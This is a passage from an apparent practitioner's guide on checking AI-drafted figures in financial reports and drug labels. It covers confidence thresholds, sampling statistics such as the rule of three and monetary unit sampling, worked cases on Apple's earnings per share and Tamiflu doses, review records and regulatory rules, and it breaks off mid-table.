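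The threshold is also hard to set reliably. The usual method is to find the lowest score at which the approved values meet the error target in a set of documents with known answers, and to use that score from then on. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tested this method on values that Claude Sonnet 5 had taken from shop receipts. Errors clustered within receipts, so 1,000 values gave only about as much information as 500 independent ones. The method missed a 10 percent error target in half of the trials, though usually by little.

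A more elaborate scoring model performed worse, despite approving 41.6 percent of values when Gurram fitted it and chose the threshold on the same receipts. Of those approved values, 12.7 percent were wrong, and the model missed the target in 95 percent of trials. Using separate receipts for the two steps brought the average error rate to 9.6 percent, but nearly half of the trials still missed the target. That version approved 31.8 percent of values on the full set. The method with the strictest guarantee approved only 6.0 percent.

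Two of Gurram's findings are more encouraging. The model's stated confidence was higher for a correct value than for a wrong one about 85 percent of the time, far more often than in the OCBC tests. When three people audited the values that the practical method had approved, they found only 1.3 percent wrong, a lower rate than the automatic marking had given, because it had counted some correct answers as errors. Confidence scores can evidently be useful for some documents and models, so a company has to test them on its own documents with its own model.

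The saving may also be small for harder questions. In an illustrative finance case in *Pinocchio*, a company that sent the least certain answers to people would still have to review 78 to 79 percent of all answers to reach 95 percent accuracy. These questions required quantitative reasoning, so a tool that only copies figures might need less review.

None of these tests used quarterly reports or drug labels. Gurram's results imply that a company trying exception-only review should validate the threshold on whole documents that weren't used to set it. KPMG notes that confidence scores also need validating. Under COSO's two conditions, a company can write the policy exceptions so that certain figures, such as net income or a maximum dose, always go to a person, whatever their confidence scores. Someone should also regularly check some of the unflagged figures, since errors in those figures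 never reach the exception queue.

Flags from exact rules are different because the software is checking a fact, such as whether the revenue in the management discussion matches the revenue for the same period in the income statement. People can safely skip the matches, provided someone has already tied out the income statement.

### Matching depth to the figure

The table applies this to common types of figure. It assumes that automatic checks have already run and that someone also reads the whole document for plausibility. Only the second person on the master production record is a legal requirement. The other entries are judgements based on the evidence.

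| Type of figure | Example | Depth of review |
|---|---|---|
| Copied into the financial statements or notes | Goodwill | Tie-out of every figure, including its unit and period |
| Repeated from the statements | Revenue in the management discussion | Exceptions only, with flags from exact rules |
| Calculated | Profit margin | Re-performance in code, with a tie-out of the inputs |
| Estimated | Reserve for returned goods, shelf life | Re-performance by someone who records an estimate before seeing the draft |
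| Forecast in an earnings release | Expected change in margin | Tie-out to the approved forecast, and re-performance of what it implies for the year |
| Background detail of little consequence | Number of offices | A sample |
| Strength or dose in a drug label | 0.25 mg tablet | Tie-out by two people working independently, whatever the confidence score |
| Side-effect rate | Headache in 12 percent of patients | Re-performance by retyping from the trial table, with software comparing the results |
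| Master production record | Weight of active ingredient per tablet | Re-performance by the second person whom US rules require |

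## Decide between checking every figure and checking a sample

Checking a sample can show how often a drafting tool is wrong, but it is a poor way to make sure a particular document is right. To be 95 percent confident that none of a report's 2,000 figures is wrong, a reviewer would have to check 1,900 of them. A company should therefore check every published figure that would matter if it were wrong, and use samples to test its tool and the thousands of records behind those figures.

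The cost rule, p · d · L > c, leads to the same policy. It gives the same result for all figures with the same error rate, potential loss and cost of checking, so it favours checking all of them or none. Checking one in five makes sense only as a way to estimate p.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of all figures are wrong and the errors are independent. The chance that a random sample of n figures contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. If 1 percent of figures are wrong, a sample of 299 will be clean just under 5 percent of the time. Someone who finds 299 correct figures can therefore rule out an error rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. For small error rates, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. This gives a simple formula:

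**95 percent upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / n**

The Canadian statistician Hanley described this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise call an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Manufacturers also use the rule. *Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) points out that 30 tests without a failure only show that the failure rate is below 10 percent.

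Auditors use the same arithmetic. In an example from PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US public companies, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the true rate probably isn't above 5 percent. But a company can't use the same sample size to show that its drafts are accurate. A deviation here means that staff didn't follow a control, such as getting the required approval for an invoice, and the amount on that invoice may still be right. And a 5 percent error rate would mean 100 wrong figures in a report with 2,000.

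Auditors sometimes use even smaller samples. GAO (2026), the financial audit manual of the US Government Accountability Office and federal inspectors general, gives a sample size of 45 for testing a control at 90 percent confidence. The manual allows the lower confidence level because auditors generally get further evidence from other tests.

The upper bound is a cautious limit on the error rate, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a cautious bound in later calculations can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a company knows from long experience that its current tool gets 0.8 percent of figures wrong, and a new tool gets 300 out of 300 right. The upper bound on the new tool's error rate is 1 percent. If the company treated that as an estimate, it would keep the old tool, although the new one is probably better.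 Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the sample with what is already known about the likely error rate.

The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if the sample contains one error and to 6.3 if it contains two. A reviewer who finds one error in 299 figures can therefore claim only that the rate is below about 1.6 percent. The reviewer should normally count a figure as an error if nobody can find its source, as auditors generally do with items they can't test. Otherwise the reviewer might leave out the figures that the tool invented.

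### Reviewers who miss errors

The rule of three assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If she catches only a share d of them, a sample can look clean when it isn't, and the bound becomes:

**95 percent upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / (n · d)**

If a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, finding no errors in 299 figures only shows that the error rate is below about 1.7 percent. The table gives the number of figures that must all appear correct to support a stronger claim.

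| Error rate to rule out | Reviewer catches every error | Catches 80 percent | Catches 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 74 | 99 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 373 | 498 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 3,744 | 4,992 |

The PCAOB's standard calls this problem nonsampling risk. It says that an auditor could examine every item and still fail to recognise an error, but that good planning and supervision can make the risk negligible. (An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.) That claim is hard to accept when someone only reads the figures, because people in the experiments found only about 60 percent of spreadsheet errors. It is more plausible if someone retypes the sampled figures from their sources and software compares the results.

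AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide from the US accountants' institute, defines a representative sample as one whose results should correspond to what the auditor would have found by examining all the items in the same way. A carelessly checked sample therefore indicates only what a careless check of the whole report would have found.

With these numbers, a company would need a lot of evidence to justify checking less. In the earlier cost example, a $5 check was worthwhile as long as more than about 1 figure in 1,200 was wrong. To show that the error rate was below that, reviewers who catch 60 percent of errors would have to check about 6,000 figures without finding an error, which is all the figures in three 2,000-figure reports. By then, the company would have done the full review it wanted to avoid, and a model update could make the evidence obsolete.

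### Errors that come in blocks

Because one wrong scale can spoil a whole column, ten correct figures from one column are weaker evidence than ten from different columns. Statisticians account for this by calculating an effective sample size:

**Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)**

Here m is the number of figures sampled from each column, and r is the correlation between errors in the same column. r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the figures in a column are always all right or all wrong. The table applies the formula to a sample of 300 figures, ten from each of 30 columns, in which the reviewer found no errors. It assumes that the reviewer missed none.

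| Correlation within a column | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0 percent |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9 percent |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5 percent |
| 1 | 30 | 10 percent |

In Gurram's test on shop receipts, 1,000 values gave only as much information as about 500 independent ones. A reviewer can avoid most of this loss by choosing figures at random from as many tables and documents as possible, instead of checking everything in a few tables. A reviewer who checks 300 figures from one quarterly report also learns little about the next report, because a single bad prompt or wrong source file could affect a whole draft.

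A sample can also mix figures with very different error rates. GAO tells auditors to draw separate samples from different locations if their controls are not part of one system, and the same logic applies to the parts of a report. The small models in Nandula's test were far less accurate on numbers in running text than on figures in the main statements. A company that sampled mostly from the statements could easily underestimate the error rate in its management discussion, so it should sample the two separately, even though that means checking more figures.

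### Monetary unit sampling

Auditors often care more about the dollar size of an account's error than about the number of wrong entries. In monetary unit sampling, they select individual dollars and check the items that contain them, so a customer balance of $2 million is ten times as likely to be selected as one of $200,000.

Suppose customers owe a company $400 million, and the auditor sets a tolerable misstatement of $10 million. Under the PCAOB's standard, this is the largest error the account could contain, in combination with errors elsewhere, without making the financial statements materially wrong. If the auditor expects no errors and wants 95 percent confidence, the procedure is:

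1. Divide $10 million by 3 to get a sampling interval of about $3.33 million.
2. Pick a random starting dollar within the first interval.
3. List all the balances with a running total, and select the balance that contains the starting dollar and each one that contains a dollar 3.33 million further along.
4. Check the selected balances against outside evidence, such as confirmations from customers.

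Dividing $400 million by the interval gives 120 selections. If all the selected balances are right, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the account is not overstated by more than $10 million. This is the rule of three again, since 3/120 is 2.5 percent, and 2.5 percent of $400 million is $10 million. The auditor is certain to select every balance of at least $3.33 million.

A sample of 120 is large enough only if the auditor finds no errors in it. Suppose one selected balance is recorded at $500,000 but should be $400,000. The balance is overstated by 20 percent, so the auditor assumes the same for the whole interval of $3.33 million, which gives an overstatement of $0.67 million. With an allowance for chance, this raises the upper bound on the account's overstatement from $10 million to about $11.2 million, which is above the tolerable amount. An auditor who expects some errors should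 start with a larger sample.

Auditors can also use smaller samples if they have other evidence about the account. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* reports that seven large UK audit firms generally require 90 to 95 percent confidence for the most serious risks but about 70 percent for medium ones. At 70 percent, the 3 in the calculation becomes 1.2, and about 48 selections would be enough. The reviewers also found audit teams that claimed assurance from other procedures with little or no explanation, and some had tested too few items as a result. A company that reduces its own samples should write down its reasons.

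The method goes back to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who began studying statistical sampling in the late 1950s. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, the usual estimates of total error failed when a sample contained no errors, because they implied that there was no uncertainty. Stringer and Frederick Stephan of Princeton University developed a method that still gave a sensible upper bound on the total error.

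Selecting by dollar also makes sense because large balances are wrong more often. A 1981 study of 55 sets of customer balances, chosen because they contained many errors, found a median error rate of 2.4 percent per balance. A later analysis of the same audits found a median of 4.0 percent per dollar. Durney, Elder and Glover (2014) found low error rates in practice and concluded in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling* that earlier criticisms of auditors' sampling techniques may not be a serious concern in most cases. Their data come from accounting records and predate AI drafting, so they don't show that small samples are safe for AI-drafted figures.

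### Where monetary unit sampling fails

Monetary unit sampling works well for finding overstated balances because overstating a balance makes it more likely to be selected. The method assumes that no balance is overstated by more than its recorded amount, which is usually true of money that customers owe.

Understating an amount makes it less likely to be selected. A $2 million debt to a supplier has a 60 percent chance of being selected if the company records it correctly, a 6 percent chance if the company records it as $200,000, and no chance if the company leaves it out. This makes the method a poor choice for unpaid bills, where *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports that errors tend to be understatements.

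The PCAOB's standard advises auditors looking for omissions to sample from a source that would include the missing items. For example, they can sample later payments to find unrecorded purchases, or shipping documents to find unrecorded sales. A reviewer of an AI draft can do the same by picking accounts from the ledger and checking that they appear in the draft.

Percentages and share counts don't belong in a list of dollars. Nobody can add a profit margin of 1.6 percent to a balance of $2 million, so a sample drawn from that list could never have included Lyft's forecast of 500 basis points. A mistake in a share count can change earnings per share without changing any balance. Drug strengths don't belong there either, because 0.25 mg is no less important than 500 mg. A reviewer can sample such figures with equal chances and use the rule of three, but this only limits how many are likely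 to be wrong and doesn't limit how much harm they could do.

### Acceptance sampling in factories

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a delivery. An inspector takes a fixed number of items at random and accepts the whole lot if no more than a set number are defective. GAO's table for testing controls works the same way. An auditor can accept a control after finding no deviations in 45 items, no more than one in 78, and so on up to four in 158.

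A company could apply this to a large batch of AI-drafted figures. The table shows how often a batch would pass under two of GAO's plans, assuming reviewers catch every error in the sample.

| True error rate | 45 figures, none wrong | 158 figures, up to four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 64 percent | 98 percent |
| 2 percent | 40 percent | 79 percent |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |

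Both plans reject about nine out of ten batches with an error rate of 5 percent. But the plan with the smaller sample also rejects more than a third of batches with an error rate of 1 percent, so it may save less work than its sample size suggests if every rejection leads to a full review.

The company has to choose its sampling plan before it sees the results. Suppose a reviewer finds one error in 45 figures, checks another 33, and applies the rule for a sample of 78. This second chance raises the probability of passing a batch with a 5 percent error rate from about 10 percent to 14 percent. GAO tells auditors not to enlarge a failed sample and evaluate it with the same tables.

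Acceptance sampling suits goods whose buyer can tolerate a few defects and replace them. A factory that accepts a lot with 1 percent bad screws can throw those screws away, but a reader can't tell which 1 percent of figures are wrong. US drug rules make a similar distinction, allowing a sample of finished packs but offering 100 percent examination as one safeguard for cut labels. In a financial report, acceptance sampling works for background details such as the number of offices, provided that a failed sample leads to a tie-out of the whole batch.

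### Worked case: Apple's earnings per share

Apple's 10-K for fiscal 2025, its annual report to the SEC, has a note on earnings per share with a table of 18 figures, six for each of three years. Basic earnings per share are net income divided by the average number of shares during the year. Diluted earnings per share also count shares that employees may receive under stock awards. The last column below suggests a check and does not describe what Apple does.

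| Line | Fiscal 2025 | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | $112,010 million | Tie-out to the income statement |
| Average basic shares | 14,948,500 thousand | Re-performance from the share records |
| Extra shares from employee awards | 56,197 thousand | Re-performance in code, using all the awards |
| Average diluted shares | 15,004,697 thousand | Re-performance by adding the two lines above |
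| Basic earnings per share | $7.49 | Re-performance from unrounded inputs |
| Diluted earnings per share | $7.46 | Re-performance from unrounded inputs |

The other 12 figures are for earlier years, so software can compare them all with the previous 10-K and send any difference to a person. All 18 figures should be checked, which would take an hour and a half even at five minutes each. Checking a sample of six would save an hour but miss a single wrong figure two times out of three.

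The table gives net income in millions and shares in thousands, so the reviewer should check the scales first. Monetary unit sampling would not help, because 15 of the 18 figures are share counts or per-share amounts.

Diluted earnings per share shows why the inputs have to be unrounded, since rounding can change the last cent. Dividing the printed net income by the printed number of diluted shares gives $7.464996, which rounds to $7.46, but someone who first rounded it to $7.465 would probably get $7.47. The printed figures aren't precise enough to show which is right, because net income is rounded to the nearest million dollars and a difference of about $63,000 could change the answer.

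Sampling becomes useful for the records of individual stock awards behind a reported figure. If there are 20,000 records, the reviewer could check all the largest awards, as the PCAOB's standard suggests for items where an auditor can't accept any sampling risk, and compare a random sample of the rest with the signed award agreements. If a sample of 299 has no errors, probably fewer than 1 percent of the smaller awards' records are wrong.

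That still wouldn't guarantee that the figure is correct to the cent. If 1 percent of the extra shares from awards were missing, diluted earnings per share would rise by only 0.03 cents, but here that would be enough to change the rounded figure from $7.46 to $7.47. If that difference matters given what investors expected, the company should use software to compare all the award records with a second source, such as the records of the firm that administers the awards.

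### Worked case: Tamiflu doses for children

The prescribing information for Tamiflu, an influenza medicine, includes a dosing table for children. From the age of one, the dose depends on body weight. Each dose has a matching volume of the liquid form, which contains 6 mg per millilitre.

| Body weight | Dose | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| 15 kg or less | 30 mg | 5 mL |
| 15.1 to 23 kg | 45 mg | 7.5 mL |
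| 23.1 to 40 kg | 60 mg | 10 mL |
| 40.1 kg or more | 75 mg | 12.5 mL |

The full table has more columns, including the number of capsules to dispense. If it contains 60 figures and the AI tool drafting it has a 0.5 percent chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995^60, or 26 percent. If one figure is wrong, a random sample of 20 will miss it two times in three.

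The next table compares the options. Each reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors in the figures she checks, and r is the correlation between two reviewers' misses.

| Review | Chance that at least one error remains |
|---|---|
| None | 26 percent |
| One person checks 20 figures | 20 percent |
| One person checks all 60 | 5.8 percent |
| Two people check all 60, r = 0.5 | 3.5 percent |
| Two people check all 60, r = 0 | 1.2 percent |

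At $5 per figure, two full checks would cost $600 and the sample would cost $100. Saving $500 is a poor reason to accept a 20 percent chance of publishing a wrong figure in a dosing table for children.

The 1.2 percent is optimistic because 80 percent is a high detection rate and two reviewers rarely miss errors independently. If each caught only 50 percent of errors and r were 0.5, the chance of a remaining error would be about 11 percent. If both people instead retyped the figures from the approved source, the result should be closer to 1.2 percent.

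A single mistake can also make several figures in this table wrong. Tamiflu's liquid form used to contain 12 mg per millilitre, so an AI tool that took the volumes from an old label would make all four half what they should be. A random sample of 20 figures would include at least one of the four about 81 percent of the time, much more often than it would include a single wrong figure. Dividing each dose by its volume would expose the error every time, unless the draft also gave the old concentration. The reviewer therefore has to compare the draft's concentration with the product's current specification before relying on that calculation.

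## Carry out the review and record it

The most important step in reviewing an AI draft is to look up each figure in its source document before seeing the draft's version. Experiments on data entry support this step, while most of the others rest on custom or logic. The reviewer also has to record what she compared, because a signature alone proves very little to a US auditor and drug regulators have detailed rules for electronic records.

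### The procedure

1. Freeze the draft and its sources by saving a dated copy of both. Otherwise the reviewer may compare Monday's draft with a ledger that changed on Tuesday.
2. List the figures the document should contain, with the unit, period and company or patient group for each, but no values. The list should come from last year's document and the reporting rules. If it came from the draft, a figure that the tool left out would be missing from both.
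3. Look up each value in its source and write it down before opening the draft. Software can then compare the two sets.
4. Redo every calculation from the values just looked up.
5. Look for listed figures that are missing from the draft, and for figures in the draft that aren't on the list.
6. Resolve each difference, find its cause, and look for other figures that the same cause could have made wrong.
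7. If anyone changes a figure later, check it again, together with every figure that repeats it or depends on it.
8. Sign the exact version that the reviewer checked.

Looking up the source first is the step with the best evidence. In a laboratory experiment, checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as typing the data twice and comparing the two versions. Auditors' estimates shifted toward a number they had just heard. But none of these experiments used financial reports or drug labels, so they don't show how much the step helps there.

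Redoing calculations in software also has good support, because language models often get them wrong without a calculator. The method for resolving differences comes from double data entry, where a third person decides which value is right. A reviewer who misreads 1 percent of 2,000 figures creates 20 false differences, and always trusting her over the draft would add 20 errors to the report.

The usual practice is to freeze the draft, recheck later changes and sign the checked version. An error at Lyft shows why rechecking matters. The finance chief's prepared remarks had the right forecast, but the release had an extra zero. A check of the forecast before someone copied it into the release would have found nothing wrong.

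Checking one item at a time can miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of production problems. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked plausible. When the company compared a few months of ratings by site, it noticed that one site had never received a high rating. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. Bhandari doesn't name the client, and the tool produced ratings, not figures. But reviewers could similarly miss that a drafting tool always used one subsidiary's accounts from the wrong month, so someone should go through the corrections every few months and sort them by source.

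### What a US audit requires of a management review

In many companies the last check is a management review control, in which a manager compares figures with what she expected and follows up on the differences. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) explains what auditors should look for in such a control. The alert creates no rules, but an auditor is likely to object to a review that falls short of it. According to the alert, confirming that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control works.

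The reviewer of an AI draft needs the competence to recognise an error, such as a June balance in a September report, and the authority to hold up the filing until somebody corrects it.

The difference that triggers follow-up has to be well below the amount that would be material. Suppose $2 million would be material, and the manager investigates only differences above $1.8 million. Two costs that are each $1.5 million too low would pass, although together they overstate profit before tax by $3 million. The level of detail also matters. If a tool records $3 million of sales under the wrong product, total revenue is still right, so a manager who compares only the total will miss the error.

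She must also form her expectations independently of the draft. *AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026), an article from the accounting and consulting firm Crowe, reports that companies increasingly use AI to draft variance reports, which explain why a figure differs from the budget or the previous year. A tool that understates a cost could also write a plausible explanation for the apparent drop, and a busy manager might accept it.

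If the review relies on a report from the company's own systems, the auditor needs evidence that the report is complete and accurate. A manager who compares the draft with a ledger extract that omits one subsidiary will confirm a wrong total. Elggren and colleagues extend this requirement to the model version and settings when AI helps produce the information.

The last requirement is proof of what the reviewer did. In the alert's example, a company has four branches, and each branch controller compares expenses with last year's and with the forecast. The controller investigates differences above the chief financial officer's threshold, and the two discuss the results. Such a review could have caught the freight error in the earlier example if the forecast was near $7.5 million and the threshold was below $2.5 million. As evidence, the company would need to keep the comparison, a record of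 how the controller investigated each difference, and the conclusion. PCAOB staff warn that comparisons with a budget or forecast may be too imprecise for complex or unpredictable accounts, which may need other controls too.

### A bare signature and a better record

In this invented example, an AI tool drafts the debt paragraph of a quarterly report and puts the debt due within a year at $84.2 million. That was the balance on 30 June, but by 30 September it had risen to $91.6 million. The company could record its review in one line, such as "Reviewed and approved, M. Ortiz, 20 October 2026", but Ortiz could have signed that without opening the ledger. The table shows a record that would be much better evidence of a review.

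| What the record holds | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The supplier's name for the model, version of 1 September 2026, extended reasoning on |
| Prompt | Debt paragraph, version 12, which K. Lind approved on 5 October |
| Sources | Ledger extract of 20 October, 08:10, in the same folder as the draft |
| Output as produced | Debt due within a year: $84.2 million |
| Value the reviewer found first | $91.6 million, the ledger balance on 30 September |
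| Cause of the difference | The tool read the column for 30 June |
| Corrections | Debt now $91.6 million; ratio of current assets to current liabilities now 1.22 instead of 1.26 |
| Other figures at risk | Ortiz looked up the other 12 figures from the extract and corrected one more |
| Reviewer and time | M. Ortiz, treasury accountant, 20 October, 14:05 to 15:10 |
| Meaning of the signature | "I compared 13 figures with the ledger, recalculated the ratio and approve the corrected text" |

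Someone who doubts this record can open the saved extract and see whether it gives $91.6 million.

The company has to save the AI tool's original output because it may not be able to reproduce it. If the corrected text overwrites the draft, the company also loses the data it needs to measure the tool's error rate.

Software can fill in the model, prompt, sources and times, which are often the same for a whole section. The reviewer has to supply the value she found, the cause of any difference and the meaning of her signature.

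Elggren and colleagues also recommend keeping the source data, prompts, settings and model versions, and they expect auditors to ask who reviewed the output and what changed over time. They are less strict about evidence of the review itself, listing "reviewer sign-off, re-performance, or documented corroboration", which suggests that any one of the three is enough. A sign-off alone would not satisfy the PCAOB's staff, and it is weaker than the evidence COSO expects when a company relies on AI.

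### Electronic signatures and audit trails for drug records

Drug companies must follow further rules on the form of the record. In the US these are in 21 CFR Part 11, which FDA issued in 1997 to let companies replace paper records and handwritten signatures with electronic ones. The EU equivalent is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which gives guidance on interpreting GMP for computerised systems. EU regulators consulted on a much longer version in 2025. The last column below follows Eleanor's (2025) summary of that draft for the consultancy PharmOut, *Annex 11 Computerised Systems in Consultation*.

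| | 21 CFR Part 11 | Annex 11 (2011) | Annex 11 (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Date and time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record; earlier entries stay readable | Changes and deletions that matter for GMP, depending on a risk assessment | Who changed what, when and why |
| Reason for a change | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| Who reviews the trail | Not mentioned | Not specified, but someone must do it regularly | People who took no part in the work, normally before the batch's release |
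| What a signature shows | Printed name, date, time and meaning | Date and time | Full name, username, role, meaning, date, time and time zone |
| Logging in to sign | Two components, such as a username and password; one may be enough for later signatures in the same session | Not specified | Full login for signing |
| Link to the record | Nobody can cut out or copy the signature to falsify another record | Permanent | Permanent, and any later change cancels the signature |

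Under the draft's rule on later changes, the software would remove the signature if someone altered a tablet strength after approval, and the quality unit would have to approve the text again. Part 11 has no such rule, so a US company has to set this up itself.

In guidance from 2003, FDA said it intended to use discretion in enforcing Part 11's paragraph on audit trails, although companies still had to meet the record-keeping duties in its other rules. Part 11 covers electronic records that FDA's rules require and records that companies submit to it. It therefore applies to an electronic master production record and to prescribing information in an application, but probably not to a medical writer's private log of the figures she checked. Annex 11 applies only to manufacturing.

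The 2011 version of Annex 11 still applies to computerised systems and will until a revised version takes effect, as the vendor Scilife notes. By April 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on the revision and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer, according to Paris. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the European Commission a final text, which is not the date by which companies would have to comply.

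Neither set of rules was written with AI agents in mind. Part 11 covers the actions of an "operator", and the draft Annex 11, according to Eleanor's summary, requires systems to log manual actions by users. When an agent edits a specification by itself, the edit is arguably neither an operator's action nor a user's manual action. If the agent works through a reviewer's account, the audit trail will attribute its changes to the reviewer. The company should give the agent its own account and log everything it does. It should never let the agent sign, because Part 11 requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual.

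A company buying a drafting tool can write these rules into the contract as specific requirements. *The Regulatory Red Herring*, a practitioner's blog post, criticises requirements such as "the system shall comply with 21 CFR Part 11" because they don't specify what the system must do. Following its advice, the contract could instead require an audit trail that records the user, time, old value, new value and reason for each change. The buyer can test this in a few minutes by changing a dose.

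### How long a review takes

At the five minutes per figure assumed earlier, one person needs about 167 hours to check a report with 2,000 figures. The reviewer spends most of that time finding the right place in the right source, so links to the sources save more time than faster reading would.

Software can also reduce the number of figures that people must check. If it can check 1,400 of the 2,000 by exact rules, because those figures repeat last year's report or another page, 600 remain. Two people splitting them need about three working days.

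Now suppose the draft reaches the two reviewers one day before the filing. In 16 hours of work they can check 192 figures at the normal pace. To check all 600, they would have 96 seconds for each. In experiments on software inspection, inspectors who hurried found far fewer errors, so the reviewers should keep to the normal pace, start with the figures where an error would do the most harm, and record the 408 they don't reach as unchecked. The finance chief can then decide whether to delay the filing or accept the risk, a choice she wouldn't know she had if the record were simply marked "reviewed".

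Five minutes is an assumption, and consultants' accounts offer little to replace it. Elggren and colleagues describe human review of AI output in finance, and Bhandari describes it at a drug company, but neither reports how long reviewers took or how many corrections they made. A company can get both numbers from its own records. Ortiz's invented review took 65 minutes for 13 figures, 2 of which were wrong.

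### Who reviews, and who configures the tool

The person who approves an AI tool's output should not also write its prompts, choose its sources or set its thresholds. Suppose Lind writes a prompt that tells the tool to use "the latest balance", but the ledger extract has no September column, so the tool uses the June balance. If Lind also reviews the draft, she may read "latest" as September and miss the error. A reviewer who sets the thresholds could also raise one to shorten their own list of exceptions. Separating these duties is an old principle of internal control, supported more by reasoning and custom than by experiments.

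Elggren and colleagues advise companies to control who can change prompts and settings, and to test and approve each change before it affects financial reporting. In the EU, the draft Annex 11 would require companies to separate duties and give each user only the access their job requires. Software may also manage that access. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) gives the example of an AI tool that removes people's access to a system without asking a human first. A person should still confirm, at least once before each report, that nobody can both change a prompt and approve the result.

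A company with a finance team of two can do this by having each person approve the other's prompts and check the resulting drafts. A company with a finance team of one will need an outside accountant for the most important figures.

Some companies reserve close review for difficult work. In an illustrative chart, Elggren and colleagues put estimates in the highest risk tier, where a person approves each output before use. They put data extraction in the lowest tier, where people only review outputs periodically for exceptions, because the task is objective and easy to verify. Periodic review may be enough for an internal schedule, but it is too little for a published figure. Even the best models in FAITH miscopied some figures, and periodic review can miss such errors even when they are easy to catch.

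A company may not know that its contractors use AI. Hubmayr, in *What You’re Not Told by AI*, points out that a drug's owner remains responsible for its quality when another firm makes, tests or packages it. He considers a contract incomplete if it doesn't mention AI, and suggests asking contractors where they use it, how their quality records show that a person reviewed the output, and what they do when the model or its prompts change. The owner could also ask for one completed review record, which would be better evidence of human review than a written policy.

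## Test whether the sign-off works

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by hiding known errors in a test draft and counting how many they find. If they catch 14 of 20, their true detection rate is probably between 46 and 88 percent. External auditors and drug inspectors instead examine who did the review, how, and what record they kept, and they can accept a review without anyone having measured its detection rate.

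### Plant known errors

A tester takes a draft, replaces some correct figures with wrong ones, deletes a few others and keeps a list of the changes. The changes should include figures from the wrong period as well as swapped digits. The reviewers should have their usual sources and time, and shouldn't know how many errors to look for.

If the tester plants 20 errors and the reviewers catch 14, the best estimate of their detection rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 46 to 88 percent. The table's last column applies this interval to the earlier example, in which 10 wrong figures reach the reviewers.

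| Errors planted | Errors caught | Plausible detection rate | Real errors missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 46 to 88 percent | 1.2 to 5.4 |
| 100 | 70 | 60 to 79 percent | 2.1 to 4.0 |
| 200 | 140 | 63 to 76 percent | 2.4 to 3.7 |

A test with twenty errors is large enough to identify a review that barely works, but too small to distinguish a good team from a mediocre one. Combining the results of several small tests over a year can give a useful estimate.

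The total can also hide a weakness. The team might have caught all 10 wrong digits and scales but only 4 of 10 omissions and wrong periods. The newest models rarely miscopy digits, so the score on omissions and periods would better predict how well the team will check those models' drafts.

If the draft also contained real errors, the test gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose the reviewers found 7 real errors as well as the 14 planted ones. If they catch 70 percent of both kinds, the draft had about 10 real errors and 3 are still in it. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of 70 percent gives a range of 1 to 8 remaining errors. Software engineers call this method error seeding, and it works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

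### Keep planted errors out of the published document

The safest test uses a rehearsal draft that nobody intends to publish, such as last year's report with the numbers changed in both the draft and its sources. The tester keeps it out of the folder used for filings. Reviewers know it is an exercise and may try harder than usual, so they probably do slightly better than they would on a real draft.

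A test on the current draft is more realistic but riskier. The tester should lock a clean master copy, give the reviewers an altered copy, and transfer only their corrections of real errors to the master. After the test, someone has to review the 20 affected figures in the master, because the reviewers saw false values there. Software should then compare the final document with the tester's list, position by position, and block its release if any planted value remains. The person who signs should know about the test, and the test should finish several days before the filing.

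A drug company shouldn't plant test errors in its live GMP system, because a wrong tablet strength in a real master production record would make that record false, whatever the tester intended.

### Compare published figures with later corrections

Planted errors show how well reviewers perform in a test. To check how well sign-off works in practice, the company can compare its published figures with later corrections, whether those were made in the next report, during the audit or after a complaint. It should leave out estimates that merely turned out differently. If the company reserved $4.2 million for returned goods and customers returned $4.6 million worth, the estimate may still have been reasonable.

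A detection rate based on known errors can be too high because it leaves out the errors nobody has found. Suppose reviewers corrected 54 wrong figures over four quarterly reports, and 6 more came to light after publication. Those counts give a rate of 54 out of 60, or 90 percent. If reviewers catch only 70 percent of planted errors, the drafts contained about 77 wrong figures, so about 23 escaped and 17 of those are still undiscovered.

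### When to review less, and when to go back

A company should have evidence from its own documents before it lightens a review. The cost rule from earlier can tell it how much. Skipping a check makes sense if p · d · L is less than c, and a test of n figures in which the reviewers find no errors puts an upper bound of about 3 / (n · d) on p. Putting the two together gives:

**Figures to check without finding an error = 3 · L / c**

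The detection rate, d, cancels out of the formula. A reviewer who misses many errors provides weaker evidence, but removing her check also costs less. The table assumes a check costs $5.

| Average loss if a wrong figure escapes | Figures to check without finding an error |
|---|---|
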